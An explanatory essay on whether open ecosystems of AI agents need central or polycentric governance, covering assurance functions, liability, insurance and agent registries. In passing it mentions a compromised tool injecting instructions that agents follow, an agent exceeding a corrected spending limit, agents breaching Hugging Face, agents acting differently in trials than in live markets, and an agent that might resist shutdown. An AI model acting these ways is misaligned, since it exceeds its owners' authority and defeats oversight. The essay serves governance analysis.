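# Central authority or polycentric governance for open ecosystems of AI agents

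## What an open ecosystem of AI agents is and what assuring it requires

An open ecosystem of AI agents is a population of software agents that have different owners and interact on shared infrastructure, and that no single party has admitted or approved in full. An agent's owner is the person or organisation that deploys it and answers for it. Such ecosystems pose a governance problem because interactions between agents can cause failures that no single owner can see or stop. One possible response is to make a designated authority, such as a regulator, platform or registry, responsible for all of the governance work or for some part of it across the whole ecosystem. Another is polycentric governance, in which several formally independent authorities have overlapping remits and take account of one another. The political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom studied such arrangements long before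 AI agents existed.

### Agents and how they come to meet

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by its loop, in which a large language model plans a step towards a goal, acts through the tools available to it, observes the result and plans again. Two layers of software surround the model. The harness runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions and can hold an action back until a person approves it. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and access to other services. A program that sends a prompt through a fixed series of steps is not an agent in this sense. Because the loop allows an agent to try a second approach when the first fails, its owner cannot list beforehand everything it will do.

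Two agents are linked whenever one can affect what the other does or knows. The link may be a message, a file that both edit or a price that both read. Every link needs a shared medium, such as a network, protocol, marketplace or registry, and agents can disturb one another through that medium even if they never exchange a message.

Until recently, one developer usually designed all the links between agents. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes the dominant pattern through 2025 as an engineered pipeline in which people fix each agent's role, workflow and objectives. Companies still mostly work this way. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found them using productivity agents for staff and narrow customer-facing agents under strict limits. Firms rarely connected agents to one another on purpose.

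Agents with different owners already interact, often because a customer uses one to deal with a business. Anybody can run a broad, open-ended agent such as those built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, and a private person doesn't need a risk department's approval. When such an agent contacts a shop's automated service desk, a system built for people becomes a multi-agent system, whether or not the shop notices. Payment companies have started to build for these agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a cardholder authorise an agent to buy things and shows the merchant and the banks that an agent made the purchase. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, lists what agents from many developers would need to work together across networks in the future: common protocols, a way to register and find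 agents, vetting of shared resources, and oversight. The open ecosystem is still forming, so much of the evidence about it comes from simulations, systems with one owner, and older networks.

### Who holds authority over the parts

Engineers call a whole whose parts have their own managers a system of systems. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) gives it two defining properties. The parts are operationally independent, meaning that each would still do useful work if the whole were taken apart. They are also managerially independent, meaning that each runs under its own management and at least partly for its own purposes. The definition does not depend on size or distance. A missile does not qualify, however complicated it is, because its motor and sensor serve no purpose outside it. An air defence network with no single acquisition or command authority is a system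 of systems. An open agent ecosystem has both properties. For example, a household's agent can keep booking appointments if a particular shop closes, and the shop does not manage the agent.

Maier then distinguished three types by their form of managerial control: directed, collaborative and virtual. Ten years later, in *Understanding the Current State of US Defense Systems of Systems*, Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) drew on eighteen American defence programmes and organisations and found a fourth type, which they called "acknowledged". The whole had its own objectives, manager and funding, but each component kept its own management, funding and authority. An international standard has since adopted all four types.

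| Type | Who holds authority over the parts | Example | Nearest case among agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager, to whose purposes the parts normally submit | An integrated air defence network | One firm's agents, run by separate departments |
| Acknowledged | A manager of the whole, who must reach agreement with owners that keep control of their parts | Many US defence systems | Sellers' agents on a marketplace with an operator |
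| Collaborative | Nobody with power to compel; the parts more or less voluntarily serve agreed purposes | The Internet, whose standards body cannot enforce its standards | Owners that adopt the same identity or messaging standard |
| Virtual | Nobody, and the parts share no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web; a national economy | Strangers' agents that meet on the open web |

On this scale, an open agent ecosystem is mostly virtual, but it is collaborative where owners have agreed on a common standard and acknowledged where a platform runs a market. Dahmann and Baldwin noted that the types coexist and overlap, and that one system can belong to several larger systems at once. For example, a merchant's agent may sell through a marketplace and also answer unknown agents on the merchant's own website.

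Maier traced many engineering failures to misclassifying systems. Builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one count on cooperation across administrative boundaries that they don't reliably get. A designer can, up to a point, require a component of a directed system to behave to its own disadvantage, but this is unlikely to work in a collaborative one. Mistaking a virtual system for a collaborative one causes a different problem, because new purposes can appear at any time. Usenet and the Web, for example, began as ways to exchange research and came to carry illegal material too. A rulebook for agents that disadvantages their owners therefore needs either the power to enforce it or a benefit that makes compliance worthwhile.

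Maier's comparison of networks does not clearly support either side of the argument about central control. The Internet's routing depended on nodes behaving well and was prone to collapse when they did not, while the centrally run telephone system had widespread blackouts.

The best-developed methods in systems engineering suit ecosystems that already have somebody in charge, so they offer limited ready-made help with open ones. According to SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in the discipline's online body of knowledge, early work concentrated on acknowledged systems because existing methods could be adapted to them, although most real cases are collaborative or virtual. *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* (2026) still deals mainly with directed and acknowledged systems because its subject is engineered hierarchies.

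### Three tiers and three grounds for trust

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by a related test, the least common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, as an insurer might to process claims internally. Trust rests on provenance, because the insurer deployed each agent and knows where it came from.

Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents and agree to be bound by one set of rules. They may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them. An agreement covers obligations, liability and disputes, and shared infrastructure handles things such as message formats, identity and monitoring. Trust is mediated, since each participant relies on the framework for what it cannot find out about the others. The report compares this to aviation, where a flight from Sydney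 to Singapore is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because a common international framework covers both.

In an open environment, no framework binds both parties to an interaction. An agent may not know who owns its counterparty, or even whether that counterparty is an agent, so the agent can trust only what it can verify. Owners can raise the minimum level of assurance by voluntarily adopting common standards and infrastructure, which the report calls polycentric governance, but it finds that no party has the standing to set rules for everyone.

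Singular governance corresponds roughly to Maier's directed type, federated governance covers the acknowledged and collaborative types, and open environments begin as the virtual type. An agent's tier depends on how its owner deploys it, regardless of its capability. Owners can change tiers without meaning to. A service desk that deals with trusted customers under accepted terms of use is in the federated tier, but it enters the open tier when it deals with an unauthenticated visitor's agent. An agent can also leave an agreed environment by following a link from a counterparty.

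### Why safe parts do not make a safe whole

Suppose three companies sell electricity, and many thousands of households have agents that switch suppliers to save money. The developer of the household agent tests it by showing it three prices, and it passes by picking the lowest every time. Each supplier tests its pricing agent by simulating a rush of new customers, and the agent passes by raising the price.

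Now one supplier cuts its price slightly. The household agents all read the same signal and switch to that supplier together. Its pricing agent detects the surge in demand and raises the price, so the households move to the next supplier, whose agent does the same, and the cycle continues. No agent has malfunctioned, and no owner would find an error in its own logs. The cycle arises because many agents make the same choice at the same moment, which a test of one agent cannot reproduce. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of loop for markets in insurance and energy. The general point is older than language models. According to SEBoK, interdependent parts that change independently can produce unpredictable behaviour in the whole even when engineers understand each part well.

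There is some evidence beyond the thought experiment. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted algorithmic pricing, even though the algorithms had no way to communicate. Those algorithms were not language-model agents, for which the evidence comes largely from simulations. In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues in which agents share a resource such as a fishery or a pasture, most runs ended in rapid depletion even though a sustainable strategy was available.

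Testing single agents is still useful, because many failures in groups of agents start as one agent's mistake, which the others accept and pass on. Barrak found that in a pipeline of a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed initial plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the earlier errors. Better agents would reduce such failures but would do little about the circling households, whose agents already work as intended.

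### A purchase that nobody oversees from end to end

A family runs an agent on its own computer and asks it to buy a washing machine. The agent searches a public directory of tools and connects to one that compares products. It then approaches several merchants. One merchant's own agent answers, quotes a delivery date and offers a discount. The family's agent accepts and pays through a payment network that recognises purchases by agents. The family, the merchant, the tool's developer, the directory and the payment network each control one piece, and nobody has approved the combination.

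Then the comparison tool receives a faulty or malicious update. It still returns tidy tables, but the rankings are skewed, or the results contain instructions that some agents follow. Purchasing agents and office assistants at dozens of other firms use the same tool, so the fault reaches all of those firms within hours, even though they have no dealings with one another. Some of their agents also pass the results on to partners. The family gets a worse machine than it should have, one merchant loses a few orders for no apparent reason, and the payment network handles only valid payments. Each effect is too small to alarm someone who sees only that one.

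Reid and colleagues present both the purchase and the failure as hypothetical cases, but several of the components already exist. Agent payments are in production, and public directories of tools are in use. Coding agents wrote many of the tools. The share of tool servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, according to research from the UK's AI Security Institute that Reid and colleagues cite.

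### The six functions of assurance

Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system behaves acceptably, and keeping that confidence up to date. For an open ecosystem, this work divides into six functions: identifying agents, admitting them, testing them together, monitoring the ecosystem as a whole, stopping failures that spread, and providing redress.

Identifying an agent means giving it a lasting identifier and tying that identifier to an accountable owner. Otherwise a dishonest agent can come back under a new name, or one party can pose as many independent participants (a Sybil attack). On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A commercial platform can issue credentials to the agents it hosts, but the family's agent is hard to identify because it is self-hosted and has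 no comparable issuer.

Someone must also decide which agents may take part, on what terms, and when to withdraw permission. In the washing-machine purchase, admission has to cover the comparison tool as well as the agents. A developer can sign each update cryptographically so that an agent can check its source before using it and reject updates from impostors. An update containing a mistake by the genuine developer would still pass this check.

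Joint testing puts agents from several owners into one trial environment, because no owner can faithfully simulate agents whose design it cannot inspect. SEBoK reports that such testing has been hard for systems of systems generally, because the parts change on separate schedules, there may be no money or authority to test the whole, and data from actual operation are often the only good measure of performance. Results also become outdated. A booking agent that did well beside a handful of rivals may face dozens with different strategies six months later.

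Monitoring is therefore more than a supplement to testing. It means looking for patterns across different owners' agents, such as prices that move together, a mass switch of suppliers, or the same odd request arriving at dozens of firms. A marketplace operator is well placed to spot these patterns, but nobody has a similar view of the open web, so owners there would have to pool records that they may prefer to keep private.

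Activity can be halted at several scales. An owner can cap how much its agent spends or how quickly it acts, a directory can withdraw a faulty tool and notify the agents that use it, and a marketplace can pause trading as stock exchanges do. Halting is difficult because agents work faster than people can confer. An unnecessary halt also does damage, and Reid and colleagues found it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped activity far beyond its own service.

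The last step is redress, which means working out who caused a harm, reversing the transaction or compensating whoever was harmed, and settling disputes. To complain about the washing machine, the family would need records from its own agent, the tool and the merchant that fit together. Each party can sign a record of what its agents did. The signature commits that party to the record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the actions took place.

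These functions require different amounts of power. *Governance & Autonomy* (Gharib, Lollini and colleagues, 2020) divides authority over an independent system into monitoring, warning and controlling, using the example of a car overtaking on a two-lane road. When the driver's view is poor, an assistance system with expert knowledge may monitor and warn, but only a system with formal authority may brake or prevent the manoeuvre if the driver cannot complete it safely. Similarly, different bodies could notice the faulty comparison tool, withdraw it and compensate the family. A single body might also be enough inside one marketplace but have no authority over agents outside it. The question is therefore which of the six functions, if any, need one body acting across the whole ecosystem, and which could be performed by several overlapping authorities.

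## The argument that someone must be put in charge

Putting a body in charge of an agent ecosystem can mean having it command the agents, set rules that bind their owners, bring the owners together, or supply a service that the owners share. Each role needs different powers, so an argument for one may not support the others.

### Four roles of an authority

A commander decides what individual agents do. In the washing-machine example, it would order every agent to disconnect from the faulty comparison tool, and they would comply. To do this, it must know where the agents are and have either technical control over them or the legal power to direct their owners within minutes.

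A rule-setter lets owners run their own agents but limits what they may do. It might require developers to sign updates to their tools and owners to keep records. It needs jurisdiction over those people, or control over something they need, such as access to a large marketplace. It also needs a way to detect and punish breaches.

A convener gets owners to agree on a standard or an emergency plan but has no power to compel them. It needs credibility, staff and money, and sometimes legal cover, since competitors who share data or agree to stop trading together may break competition law. The US standards agency NIST has taken up this role for agents and aims to foster industry-led technical standards. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the work also includes support for open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity.

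A supplier runs something that many owners use, such as an identity service, a public list of withdrawn tools or a test site. The supplier needs funds, technical skill and its users' trust, but no power over anyone who doesn't use what it provides.

One organisation may hold several roles, as a marketplace operator does when it both runs the market and writes the terms. Confusion starts when different roles share a name. Reid and colleagues list the "absence of convening authority" among the conditions that make open environments risky, but their definition covers far more than convening. They write that in such environments no party has the standing to make agents carry identities, shut them down across deployments, keep their communication readable to people, or set other rules for the population. Those are powers to command and to bind, and a body that only convened the owners would have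 none of them.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument for a designated authority runs as follows:

1. Some failures belong to the interaction between agents and to no single agent.
2. No owner can see or test the whole ecosystem.
3. No owner has the standing to compel the others.
4. Voluntary effort will undersupply the missing functions, because their benefits go to everyone, including those who contribute nothing.
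5. Therefore, somebody must designate a body to perform those functions.

Reid and colleagues provide much of the support for the premises about testing and standing, but they do not conclude that someone must be put in charge. They identify gaps that neither single firms nor voluntary coalitions can close, but they make no policy recommendation and leave legal scholars and regulators to decide whether the gaps warrant new powers.

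The claim about interaction is the best supported of the four. The electricity agents that chase one another's prices are one example. Reid and colleagues also cite experiments by Ashery and colleagues, in which populations of language models with no central direction settled on shared conventions and developed strong collective biases. A Cooperative AI Foundation report reached a similar view about new kinds of failure, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, based a call for research partly on that report.

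However, a single owner may still be able to prevent a failure that no single agent causes. An electricity supplier could hold each price for a day, or the developer of the household agent could add a random delay before it switches. Either change would dampen the cycle, and neither needs an authority once somebody has understood the problem. The premise shows that tests of single agents will miss some failures, but it doesn't establish who can fix them.

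### Testing together without a power to compel

No participant can evaluate the whole system, because it can't inspect the other owners' agents. Reid and colleagues call this a joint evaluation gap. An owner can build plausible counterparties instead, for example by running copies of its own agent against one another, but the results then depend on its guesses about how other people build their agents.

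The proposed remedy combines a shared test site, whose results go to everyone involved, with an agreement that obliges every participant to take part. The obligation works in a federated setting but not in an open environment, where no agreement binds the owners.

A group of volunteers could still do part of the work. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million from a British public research funder, is building an arena due to open in early 2027. Agents there will run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) offers a multi-million-pound prize pool and opens the challenges to anyone in the world. The arena relies on prizes to attract participants because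 it has no power to make them take part.

It also addresses the objection that dishonest owners won't turn up for voluntary testing. Paid attackers can stand in for them, though they can't reproduce everything a dishonest owner might do. Reid and colleagues point out that one example is enough to show that an agent has a capability, but showing that it lacks one would require exhaustive tests against somebody trying to hide it. An agent may also behave well in a trial and differently in a live market, where the incentives have changed. Compulsory tests would have the same weaknesses, so these are only a weak reason to prefer a regulator.

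Compulsion would help more with coverage and follow-up. A prize competition tests only the agents that teams choose to enter, and these may not include the ones most households use. An arena also can't make owners repair the weaknesses it exposes. Rivals who test one another also have to agree on what counts as a fair test. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially in tasks with external tools (The Decoder, *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*). A neutral host could ease that problem without having any power over either company.

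The premise is therefore true of single owners but not of groups. Owners lack a shared place to test their agents. A supplier can provide one, and ARIA's arena suggests that public money may be enough to create it. Live monitoring is harder to arrange this way, because a trial with volunteers doesn't show what strangers' agents are currently doing on the open web.

### What contracts, liability and insurance can compel

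The evidence that no owner can compel the rest is strongest for agents that people host themselves. Reid and colleagues observe that a commercial platform has no incentive to issue credentials to agents it doesn't control, and that no participant can make those agents adopt an identity. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds no natural central point of control among agents that different parties develop, and contrasts them with the computers that maintain a blockchain, which compete within one fixed protocol. Whoever provides an agent or its underlying model generally sets the constraints on it.

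An owner without authority over strangers can still make contracts with them, and courts will enforce those contracts. The survey notes that people trade under legally binding contracts that leave much unspecified, and that on a central platform they can rely on the operator to step in when something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent negotiates for server hardware on a marketplace. The company authorises $20,000 when it means $10,000, and corrects the limit during the talks. Its agent, which checked the limit only at the start, closes the deal above the corrected limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period in the marketplace's terms or a final check of the agent's authority would have given the company a chance to withdraw.

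Contracts bind only the people who make them. Firms harmed by the faulty comparison tool may have no contract with its developer, and would then have to rely on general liability law. That law already applies to agents in principle. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), from four British regulators, outlines how existing legal frameworks cover personal agents. The courts are therefore an existing authority with the power to compel, though it is less clear how well they would fill that role.

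*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines the usual ways of controlling somebody who acts on another's behalf, drawing on the law of agency and the economics of delegation. Monitoring is incomplete even for human agents, because it costs money and because people often hire an agent for skills they lack. AI agents are harder to monitor because they can work at a speed and scale that people can't follow, they may act unpredictably, and some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, are difficult to judge. Kolt cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the circularity of asking people to check systems that are meant to outperform people. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they are open to the same faults, and their failure would do more damage if everyone depended on them. Monitoring also only identifies a problem, and somebody still has to act on it.

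Enforcement against the agent itself is weaker still. A person who hires a human agent can dismiss them, seek legal penalties or damage their reputation. Software doesn't by default value money, freedom or its good name. A developer could give it such interests, but Kolt warns that an agent that cared about its own funds would have a conflict of interest with its owner, and one that cared about its freedom might resist being switched off.

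These objections apply to penalties aimed at software. Owners and developers do care about money, and Kolt accordingly turns to liability for the people and companies behind an agent. Three difficulties arise there:

- **Many contributors.** Designers, deployers and users may all have played some part in a harm. If liability depended on how closely each one controlled the agent, as it partly does for human agents, owners could reduce their exposure by supervising less. Kolt prefers to ask who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.
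- **Foreseeability.** The law generally limits liability for negligence to harms that a person could have foreseen. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.
- **The standard of care.** If courts expect more of specialised agents than of general ones, the best-resourced developers may stop making specialised agents and leave them to firms that make them less safely.

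*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Legislatures and courts could close some of these gaps without creating a new body. The harder cases are those Reid and colleagues describe, in which harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and the victim has no decisive contributor to sue. A court hearing a complaint about the electricity prices would find that each household agent looked for a good price and each supplier responded to demand. A rule-setter would not have to prove that any supplier was at fault before requiring suppliers to hold their prices for a day. It could also act before the harm occurred, whereas most lawsuits come afterward.

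Insurance would apply some of the pressure before an agent causes harm. An insurer that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has reason to ask for test results, spending caps and records before it offers cover, and it can charge more to owners who refuse. It also sees claims from many owners, so it may notice a pattern that no single owner could. Fire insurers in the United States set a precedent in the 1890s, when they helped pay for the electrical testing bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories.

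Agents are hard to insure because their losses can arrive together. A whole population of agents may share an identical flaw, which Reid and colleagues note does not happen among employees who think independently. Insurers cope well with thousands of separate accidents because only a few happen in any one month. But an insurer may exclude the risk of a single bad update hitting thousands of policyholders on the same afternoon, or charge more for it than owners will pay. Insurance also does not discipline owners who don't buy it. A legislature could make cover compulsory, but it would then be acting as a rule-setter.

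So the premise about standing holds for owners, but courts can still compel them if the victim can identify a defendant, prove fault and wait for a judgment. Proposals to register agents would help victims identify a defendant, but would do little about harms that are nobody's fault or failures that spread within an hour.

### When a few large firms would pay

The claim that voluntary effort will fall short rests on the free-rider problem. If a service benefits everyone whether or not they contribute, each person has a reason to leave the contributing to others. Reid and colleagues find signs of this among agents. The technical standards for decentralised identity are mature, but no widely trusted issuer exists to make credentials for agents meaningful. Firms discover incidents internally and systematically fail to share what they learn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research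 Priorities* (2026) also warns that agent providers may not converge on common standards, or keep to them if they do.

The economist Mancur Olson identified an important exception in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If one member of a group gains enough from a shared good, that member will pay for it even if nobody else does. Suppose an identity service costs C a year and is worth V to the whole ecosystem, and one firm receives a share s of that value. The firm does better by paying the entire bill than by going without whenever

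s × V > C.

If a shared good costs $10 million and is worth $100 million in total, a firm that receives 15% of the value gains $15 million and will pay the full cost alone if it must. If a hundred firms receive 1% each, each gains only $1 million, and none will pay the full cost alone. The market for agents may be closer to the first case, since a few companies supply many of the models and handle many of the payments.

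Olson also expected such groups to provide too little of the good, because the large member stops paying once any further spending would cost it more than it gains. For example, extending the identity service to self-hosted agents might cost another $5 million and bring $20 million in benefits, of which the large firm would receive only $1 million. The firm would have no reason to build the extension, even though it is worth building for the group as a whole. If there are two large firms, each may also wait for the other to go first.

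The payment companies' actions fit this pattern. Visa and Stripe launched infrastructure for purchases by agents over the same period as Mastercard. Each company can limit the benefits to its own customers and earn money from them, which reduces the free-rider problem. Payment networks are therefore likely to get better at recognizing agents without an authority. The companies are less likely to identify agents that never pay through them, or to publish warnings that help their competitors. The pressure to undersupply a function is greatest where a provider can't exclude those who don't contribute.

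Groups other than large firms can also volunteer. Elinor Ostrom's field studies found communities that maintained shared resources without a dominant member or direction by the state. Public funding can also fill a gap without compelling owners to act. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government money may be best suited to convene an identity service, but wrote in August 2026 that none had taken this on. NIST had by then begun its initiative, which includes research on identity, but research and meetings don't provide a trusted issuer.

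### From missing functions to a designated body

The conclusion that someone must be put in charge could mean that each missing function needs a provider, or that one body should provide them all. Even if all four premises were true, they would support only the first reading. ARIA could run the arena, while a payment network could identify the agents that use it, insurers could demand records, and courts could award compensation.

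The narrower claim that a particular function needs a single body across the whole ecosystem is more plausible. Whether it does depends on what happens when several providers do the same job. Two test sites are no worse than one and may catch more problems. Identity is more complicated. To defend against Sybil attacks, Reid and colleagues suggest that each person should have at most one root credential, from which the identities of all that person's agents would derive. One person can get a credential from each of two issuers if they never compare records, so the issuers need a shared check for duplicates, although they could otherwise remain separate. The case for a single decision-maker may be stronger for ecosystem-wide halts, because one operator's pause can fail to contain a problem that keeps spreading elsewhere.

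Designating an authority also doesn't by itself give it power over everyone it needs to govern. Reid and colleagues warn that the population of agents may be too unbounded, and too divided across jurisdictions, for any one issuer to cover adequately. A government can give a regulator power over companies within its territory, but the family's self-hosted agent may deal with a tool whose developer lives in another country. Owners can't govern one another because they lack standing, and a national regulator would have the same problem, though less severely. An international body would need states to grant it powers, and they may refuse.

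### How much an authority would have to know

Friedrich Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) also argues against central control, on the grounds that no planner could gather the knowledge on which an economy runs. Much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place. It changes constantly and is scattered among many people, who often can't put it into a form a planner could use. The knowledge agents act on is similar. The family may accept a slower delivery because it is moving house next month, and a merchant may offer a discount because its warehouse is full. An authority that had to approve each bargain would need to know such things about millions of transactions, and both sides have good reasons to hide their limits from anyone who might reveal them. The ecosystem would also have changed by the time the authority understood it, since every new agent alters the conditions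 the others face.

This objection is strong against a commander that tries to direct agents towards good outcomes, but weaker against a body with a limited task. Hayek's own example suggests that such a body could act on a single signal. When tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared, because the higher price is enough to make them economise. Similarly, to interrupt the electricity cycle, a market operator would need to know only how many households had switched supplier in the past hour, not why.

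Somebody still has to choose the signal and the level at which to act on it. Reid and colleagues describe choosing thresholds as non-trivial even for limits on a single agent. A threshold that is too low will stop households from responding to a real bargain, while one that is too high will let the cycle run for days. A narrow signal also misses unexpected failures. For example, a count of switches would show nothing unusual if the comparison tool were steering buyers towards worse washing machines. Several authorities with smaller remits would each have less to learn and could stay closer to the people with the relevant knowledge, but they might again leave nobody watching the whole pattern.

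The knowledge objection is therefore strongest against bodies that must judge whether agents' behaviour is good, and weaker against those that watch for a known pattern. It barely applies to a body that only records who is responsible for each agent, since that body needs little more than an identifier, an owner's name and a working address.

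## Registries of agents as the central authority

Hayek's objection about knowledge has little force against a registry, because its operator only records who is responsible for each agent and shares that information with others. Legal scholars published several plans for such registries in 2026, and in November Estonia's cabinet approved a bill to create one. The plans differ on whether the law must require owners to register their agents. Some supporters also expect registration to make agents safer, which is different from making them easier to trace.

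### From an identifier to a permitted scope

If the family that bought the washing machine wants to register its purchasing agent, the registry's operator has to issue an identifier, link it to the family, record what the agent may do, answer merchants' questions about the agent, and withdraw the entry if something goes wrong.

Issuing an identifier is harder for software than for people. An owner can clone an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another, as Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) noted in an article that drew on a workshop of 25 specialists. They want a system that can handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and agents that exist for 20 years. If the family's agent starts forty copies of itself to negotiate with forty shops, a single shared identifier won't show which copy made an offer, while separate identifiers would create forty entries that are obsolete within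 hours. The article also calls for a record of each agent's ancestry, which would at least help anyone who finds a fault in the original look for its copies.

An identifier alone does not prove who is using it. Every Estonian resident has a personal code that appears on invoices and class lists, but a stranger who learns it cannot sign in without an ID card or a phone-based credential, and its PIN. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, calls the code "an address, not a lock" in his personal essay *Built for Delegation* (2026). An agent therefore also needs a credential, such as a cryptographic key, to prove that a registry entry belongs to it. The registry's operator must also verify the owner's identity. Britain's company register accepted directors' details largely unchecked until a 2023 law gave its staff stronger powers to verify them, and a register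 of agents with the same weakness would soon list many invented owners.

The permitted scope is set out in a mandate, which specifies who grants a power, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. Estonians already use mandates between people. An accountant files a client's taxes under her own identity, using rights the client has granted, and Ilves counts more than 190 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. The family's mandate might let its agent spend $900 on one washing machine before Friday. But recording a limit doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. When the company buying server hardware corrected its limit during the talks, its agent never checked the limit again. A registry would have helped only if the agent or the seller had queried it just before closing the deal.

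A registry that anyone can search would compromise privacy by revealing which agents a person runs. In the design from the workshop, a third-party registry gives each agent a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a number plate, it doesn't show a merchant the owner's name, but the merchant can ask the registry to trace it. In login systems, "pairwise" means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two shops can't combine their records of one customer. This protects the owner's privacy, but it also prevents anyone from following the agent's behaviour across merchants without help from the registry's operator.

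The identifier links to an "agent profile", which names the owner and states what the agent is allowed to do and who approved those permissions. The profile also lists the agent's components, including the underlying model and the evaluations it has been through. A merchant may ignore identity, check only that the agent has an identifier, or ask for parts of the profile. A neutral party could hold the sensitive parts in escrow and release them through legal process if the agent caused harm.

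### Removing an entry and stopping an agent

Revoking an agent's registration does not stop the program from running, so revocation matters only if other people refuse to deal with the agent. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a law requiring everyone who transacts with an agent to verify its registration. Revocation would then work as an "off-switch" that quickly ends the agent's economic value. She makes a parallel proposal for the most advanced AI models, with penalties for commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is registered. Buyers would do most of the policing, and a foreign developer would have to register to reach the market.

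How quickly removal from the register stops an agent depends on how often merchants check it. If they check once a day, an agent that makes ten purchases a minute can make up to 14,400 more after its removal. For models, Hadfield suggests that buyers might verify registration at every call. Checking that often would remove the delay, but every transaction would then require a query to the registry. An outage could stop trade, and the operator's logs would show who deals with whom.

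Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, place the check beside the agent instead. Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), registers each agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. A plug-in called a legal interlock first confirms that the agent is still the same registered object, then compares each consequential act with machine-readable terms set by the owner and any relevant counterparty. It then allows the act, denies it, escalates it to a responsible person or forwards it to another system for a decision.

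A central control plane holds the agent's current legal status and sends revocations to the interlocks. An interlock that loses contact works from a snapshot with built-in limits, and when a limit expires, the agent's authority narrows or ends without any new message. The interlock also sends back a record of each governed act, so evidence survives even if an agent exists for only thirty seconds. This works only if every agent, and every copy of an agent, carries an interlock, and a dishonest owner would leave it out. Blycha and colleagues therefore argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, which again relies on the people dealing with an agent to refuse it if it is unregistered.

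The workshop's design is less strict because verification is optional, but this also makes revocation weaker. An agent that has lost its registration can keep trading with anyone who doesn't check its status. That may be acceptable for a $20 purchase. For larger risks, Hadfield and colleagues would let particular sectors require identification, much as a person needs it to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

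An intruder, however, doesn't need anyone to agree to deal with it. Hadfield and colleagues cite the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which investigators eventually traced to OpenAI, and worry that the next attacker may cover its tracks. Such an attacker won't give its victim a valid identifier either. Registration could still make attacks harder to prepare if companies required it before renting out AI chips or opening accounts. The article gives both as examples of activities for which agents should have to provide more information.

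### Directories and legal registers

"Registry" can mean two kinds of record. A directory lists names, addresses and abilities so that agents can find tools or one another, and an error in it sends an agent to the wrong place. A legal register establishes who is legally responsible for an agent, so an error can leave a victim suing the wrong person. Hadfield's model for registering agents is the company register. It names someone who will accept court papers on the company's behalf and gives their address, so a claimant doesn't have to track down the shareholders.

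*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes binding an agent to a legal identity from certifying how it behaves, and treats an agent ID as able to carry both kinds of information. An ID can help investigators establish which agent took part in an incident, but reporting the incident and reversing the agent's actions require separate systems.

Most of the technical systems in use or on offer are directories or access-control tools. They differ in who can remove an entry and what effect removal has.

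| System | Who runs it | Who can remove an entry | What removal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry, a public catalogue of tool servers | The open-source project behind the Model Context Protocol | The project's maintainers | Makes the tool harder to find; agents that have its address can still connect |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Microsoft, for each customer organisation | The customer's administrators | Stops the agent from getting new access to systems that rely on that organisation's directory |
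| NANDA, a project begun at MIT | Several operators, linked by a shared index | The operator that holds the entry | May leave copies or other entries elsewhere |

A company's own administrator has the most power to disable an agent because the company's directory also controls access, but that power extends only to systems that trust the directory. The public catalogue has a wider audience but less effect. Neither type of registry determines who is liable. Blycha and colleagues observe that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and that it had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

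### Compulsory and voluntary registration

Hadfield argues that private registries can govern relations between their members, or between the parties to a transaction, but not relations with outsiders. For example, a firm harmed because a stranger's agent passed on a faulty product ranking never agreed to any registry's rules. In Hadfield's view, a patchwork of private registries would leave gaps, and only public registration would cover third parties.

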